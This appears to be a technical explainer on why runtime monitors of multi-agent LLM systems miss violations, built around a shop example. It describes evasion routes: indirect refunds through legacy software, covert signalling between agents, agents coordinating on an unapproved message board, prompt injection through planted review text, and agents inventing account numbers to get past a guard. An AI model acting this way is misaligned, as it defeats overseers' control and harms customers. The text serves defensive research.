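A monitored run with no reported violations does not prove that the agents behaved correctly. A missing field in the record can hide a violation, and the written rules may be wrong or omit a requirement. When agents share no log, the monitor assesses each agent by the information that had reached that agent. An obligation without a deadline, such as sending a notice, may also still be unfulfilled.

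A run with no violations can also leave the customer's problem unsolved. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues summarise a study in which a guard stopped up to 94% of the forbidden actions that agents attempted on τ-bench, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked the normal route, the agents invented account numbers and policy codes to get past the identity check, and when it blocked those, they invented more. The finding comes from one study of two open-weight models, and the survey gives it the lowest certainty rating. In Agent-C's tests on the same benchmark, by contrast, agents completed slightly more tasks with a guard than without one. The shop should still record whether each customer's problem was solved, because the monitor's verdict doesn't include that.

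### Actions and messages that bypass the gate

A monitor can miss refunds and replacements that agents bring about indirectly. Suppose the refund agent may change an order's status, and the shop's old order software automatically refunds any order marked "lost in transit". When the agent marks order 17 as lost, the software refunds €60. The trace contains a permitted status change but no refund, so the monitor would still let the replacement agent send a kettle, despite the ban on replacing a refunded order. An agent with a web browser might also issue a refund on the payment company's site, and one with an email account could ask a warehouse employee to send the parcel.

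The best protection is to leave the agents no other way to act. Only the orchestrator should hold the passwords for the payment system and the warehouse, and the agents' machines should reach the network only through the gateway. Someone also has to check what each permitted tool causes other software to do.

The shop can check this work every night by comparing the trace with the payment company's statement and the warehouse's dispatch list. A refund that appears on the statement but not in the trace reveals a route that the shop overlooked. By then the money has gone. The comparison also works only for effects that an outside party records, so it would miss customer files that an agent has copied to another server.

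According to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, ContrAgent's counters also rely on the surrounding software to report events faithfully, and protecting that software is outside the paper's scope.

Messages are harder to contain than payments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents at OpenAI coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had approved.

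Hidden messages matter little for the shop's ban, because whatever the refund and replacement agents agree on, neither can pay or ship without the gate. They matter more when a rule relies on two agents judging a case separately. For example, the refund agent could write in the notes on order 17 that the photo shows a clear crack, and the approval agent might read the note and approve without examining the photo. Approval 31 would then satisfy every formula without adding a second opinion.

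The shop could stop the approval agent from reading those notes. But agents can also signal through permitted choices, such as the order in which they take cases or the wording of a reason. Removing all such choices would leave the agents very little to decide.

### Meaning in free text

A check of tool calls can miss attacks that involve no malicious call. In ContrAgent's replay of the AgentDojo attacks, these made up 82% of the attacks that it failed to stop. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it give the user a false answer. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call, but the values in it were legitimate in themselves, so the rule against suspicious recipients did not flag it.

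Both kinds could occur in the shop. The refund agent might write to the customer promising both a refund and a new kettle. Sending a message is permitted, and since no payment or parcel follows, the agent hasn't broken the ban, but the shop won't keep the promise. Or planted text in a product review might lead the agent to refund order 18 instead of order 17. If both orders belong to the same customer, both have approvals, and the money goes to her own card, only the conversation shows that she complained about order 17.

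A check that compares values can also miss information that a model has rewritten. ContrAgent's check for recipients that come from a tool's output works for copied addresses, even with other text around them. It might miss an address that the agent assembled from a description in the planted text.

The obvious remedy is a second program that reads the text. One classifier that looks for planted instructions in AgentDojo illustrates the cost:

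| Defence for GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% |
| classifier | 7.95% | 41.9% |

The classifier stopped slightly more attacks than ContrAgent but also blocked a large share of the ordinary work. The comparison somewhat favors ContrAgent, because its figures come from a replay in which the researchers already knew many of the legitimate recipients. A text classifier is probably more useful for flagging messages for staff to review than for blocking them.

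Important commitments are better kept out of free text. The shop already sends refund notices through a fixed template, and it could do the same for every promise of money or goods, with a gate on each template. An agent could still make a promise in an ordinary chat message, so staff or a second model would have to watch for that.

### Harm made of permitted steps

In one of ContrAgent's examples, a refund needs an earlier approval and may not exceed $42. Even with the approval in the trace, the monitor blocks a $50 refund. But it would permit five $40 refunds, totaling $200, because the rule checks each amount against the limit separately.

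Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call this a *compositional authorization failure*, in which every step passes its own check but the steps together violate what the user authorized. They tested it with an agent that shares calendar information and could exceed the user's agreed disclosure limit through a series of small disclosures. With no guard, an agent based on Qwen3-30B exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose left 20 failures, a difference that could easily be chance. A guard that added up the disclosures left none and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs.

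A cumulative limit therefore works when someone knows what to count and how much is too much. The experiment supplied both. (It also depended on the model, because an agent based on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.)

What to count is less obvious for refunds. If the shop limited the total to $100, that limit would stop the third $40 refund.

| Refunds that the limit adds up | Five refunds of $40 that still pass |
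|---|---|
| for one order | one refund on each of five orders |
| to one customer account | one refund to each of five accounts that the same person opened |
| to one bank card | two refunds to the card and three as store credit |
| to one address within 24 hours | one refund a day for five days |

Adding up refunds over broader groups catches more of these cases but also blocks more honest customers. If the shop adds up refunds by address, for example, all the students in a residence hall share one limit. The shop could apply a narrow limit at the gate and have staff review larger groups once a week, though some money will already be gone by then.

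Some harms come from a combination of actions rather than a sum. An agent might tell a caller that a certain customer has bought a suitcase, where she lives, and in which week she wants no deliveries. Each answer looks harmless, but from all three a burglar could work out when her house will be empty. A formula can forbid this combination, just as it can forbid giving both a refund and a replacement, but only if someone thinks of the combination first.

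### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose the refund agent reads in an earlier complaint about the kettle that another customer is threatening to sue. It offers the current customer a full refund of €60. Without that threat, it would have offered a €20 voucher. The shop permits both offers, and neither message mentions the threat. But the shop may well require that a reply to one customer not depend on another customer's secret, and the agent would then have broken that requirement.

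Nobody can find this violation by examining only the run that took place, because the violation is a difference between that run and another one. The shop's earlier rules are all *trace properties*. A trace property is a set of traces, and a run satisfies it if its trace is in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces. It applies to the whole set of runs a system can produce, so it can require certain runs to resemble each other.

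The standard example is *non-interference*. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) defines it as a relation between traces, requiring that any two traces with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. It is called a 2-safety property because two runs are enough to prove a violation, while one run is enough for an ordinary safety property.

Strict non-interference would be too strong for the shop. Other customers' orders determine how many kettles are left, for example, and the reply may depend on that. Pandey and colleagues use a version with room for such exceptions. A set of runs S satisfies it if, for all t and t′ in S,

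low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) → α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In the shop, the four parts mean the following:

- low(t) is what the customer asked and what the shop knows about her own order.
- hi(t) is the data about other customers, and D selects the part that may affect the reply, such as the number of kettles in stock.
- obs(t) is the reply.
- α selects the part of the reply that counts, such as the type and amount of the offer but not the greeting.

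The run with the lawsuit and the run without it agree on everything to the left of the arrow but lead to different offers, so together they violate the formula.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges each run separately and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this requirement. If S contains only one run, t and t′ are the same, and the formula is true. Every run is therefore acceptable by itself, and a monitor that flags one has raised a false alarm. In practice, this means that replacing the monitor with a better one won't help if the new monitor also judges one run at a time.

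In one experiment, nine language models judged a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy slot was an ordinary meeting and the assistant offered slot 10. In the other, the same slot was a confidential interview and it offered slot 11, so its offer depended on why she was busy. When the judges reviewed one action at a time, eight of them approved every step in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked a step in 3 trials. When they could compare the two runs, eight judges flagged the problem in all 30 trials. Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in only 17, so comparing runs can expose the problem but doesn't guarantee that a judge will catch it.

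#### Why tracking data isn't enough

If a monitor labels confidential data the way Tether labels files, it can enforce the rule that no labelled value reaches a reply. That rule catches an agent that copies the words "threatening to sue" into its message.

The monitor doesn't catch the offer of €60, because that amount comes from the customer's own order and carries no label. The secret affected only which offer the agent chose. The monitor could instead label everything the model writes after reading the other customer's complaint, but then it would block nearly every later reply, including those that would have been the same without the secret. Data tracking in a single run therefore only approximates the requirement, because it misses some influence or blocks acceptable replies, depending on how far the labels spread.

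Pandey and colleagues classified six published defences from their descriptions, without running the software. They found that several track data but none compares two runs with the same purpose. Comparing runs is feasible, though. MELON, a defence mentioned in work on ContrAgent, detects planted instructions by running the agent again with the user's request hidden. If the agent takes the same action, the instruction probably didn't come from the user.

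#### What comparing runs leaves open

The shop could test its refund agent by giving it the same complaint many times, including the lawsuit in the files for half of the runs. Suppose the agent offers a full refund in 30 of 100 runs with the lawsuit and in 20 of 100 without it. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the lawsuit had no effect. A larger sample would help, but Pandey and colleagues also show that no finite number of samples can settle the question with certainty for every possible agent, because an influence may be too small to appear in them.

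A looser requirement, *generalized non-interference*, allows such variation. It requires only that any reply possible with one secret is also possible with every other secret. This is too loose for the shop, because an agent would pass even if it offered €60 in 90% of runs with the lawsuit and in 10% without it. Both offers remain possible in both cases.

The comparison also depends on which differences count. When Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant, their first analysis found a significant leak because their program counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. The raw outputs showed that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. After correcting the analysis, they found no leak in 80 runs, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7%.

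Samples aren't enough to prove that a property holds for all runs. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence at the boundary between agents and their tools, uses non-interference as a standard but doesn't claim to achieve it. One difficulty it raises is that such a proof needs an adequate model of both runs being compared, and a tool's code doesn't determine which inputs an agent will give it.

More simply, the shop could keep the secret from the agent that writes the reply. Ordinary code could search the old complaints and give the refund agent only the number of reports about cracked kettles. If the agent receives nothing else about other customers, the lawsuit can't affect its offer. Pandey and colleagues recommend this approach in general terms, but note that the agent also loses any useful information in the data it no longer receives. The shop must also make sure that the lawsuit doesn't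 reach the agent through another agent's message.

### Runs that have not happened

The monitor can't check actions that an agent has not yet proposed. Before the shop opens, it may want to know that no run can get both a refund and a replacement past the gate. Model checking the orchestrator can show whether this holds, even though nobody can write an accurate model of the refund agent.

Dantas and colleagues describe AgentVerify, a system that uses a finite-state model of the software around a language model and assumes the language model may give any answer. A rule that holds for every possible answer also holds for the language model in use today and for any that replaces it.

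If the shop models its gate without reservations, the model checker would find the race in which the gate permits a replacement while the refund is still running. A live test would expose this race only if two calls happened to overlap. With reservations added to the model, the checker finds no such run. The shop could then let the orchestrator crash at any step in the model and check again. If the gate sends a payment before saving the reservation, the checker would find a run in which the crash erases the reservation and the replacement goes through.

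A model checking result applies to the model, which may differ from the program. If the model saves reservations at the right moment and the real code doesn't, customers can still get both. Model checking also can't show that the refund agent will send its notice, because an agent modeled as able to give any answer may also do nothing. It can show that a notice goes out if the orchestrator sends the notice itself and the model includes a working mail system. The model must also be finite, which is a problem if agents can start an unlimited number of other agents or rewrite the workflow as they go.

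#### The cost of several agents

Suppose each agent can be in one of six states: idle, writing a call, waiting for the gate, waiting for a result, finished or failed. The checker has to consider every combination of agent states that can occur.

| Agents | Joint states |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6³ = 216 |
| 10 | 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 |
| 20 | 6²⁰, about 3.7 million billion |

Sixty million states are often still manageable, but that count leaves out the order and the messages. If the order can be in four states and each of the ten agents has a mailbox that is either full or empty, the total rises to 60,466,176 × 4 × 2¹⁰, or about 248 billion.

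Many of these combinations may be equivalent. If the ten agents are identical copies and the rule doesn't distinguish between them, the checker only needs to track how many are in each state. That leaves 3,003 combinations instead of 60 million. The shop's refund, replacement and approval agents have different powers, so the checker can't merge them this way, but it can merge several copies of the refund agent. It can also check the ban for a single order, since all orders follow the same rules, but limits that apply across a customer's orders need a larger model.

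According to Dantas and colleagues, the time needed to check a single agent's model against a formula in a standard branching-time logic grows polynomially with the size of the model. For several agents running at the same time, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known method solves them all in polynomial time. Small systems may still be easy to check, but there is no general way to avoid the growth shown in the table.

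Some questions about strategies are harder still. For example, the shop might ask whether the refund and approval agents can together ensure that a customer gets her money, whatever the replacement agent does. In the basic logic for such questions, a program can find the answer in polynomial time if every agent knows the full state of the system. If the agents have incomplete information about each other and remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case. Dantas and colleagues regard incomplete information as the realistic case because agents built on language models don't observe each other's reasoning.

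Perfect memory is less realistic. An agent with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many strategies, so a program could in principle try them all, though in practice there would be far too many. The ban on order 17 avoids this difficulty. If the model lets every agent propose any call at any time, it includes everything the agents could do by working together, and the checker only has to determine whether any run breaks the rule.

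We have little evidence on how well runtime checking works for real systems of language-model agents. Two of the survey's 38 studies verify several agents together, one on robots in manufacturing and the other on AgentVerify. Both merge the whole system into a single automaton instead of modelling agents that act at the same time. The survey rates the AgentVerify study at high risk of bias.
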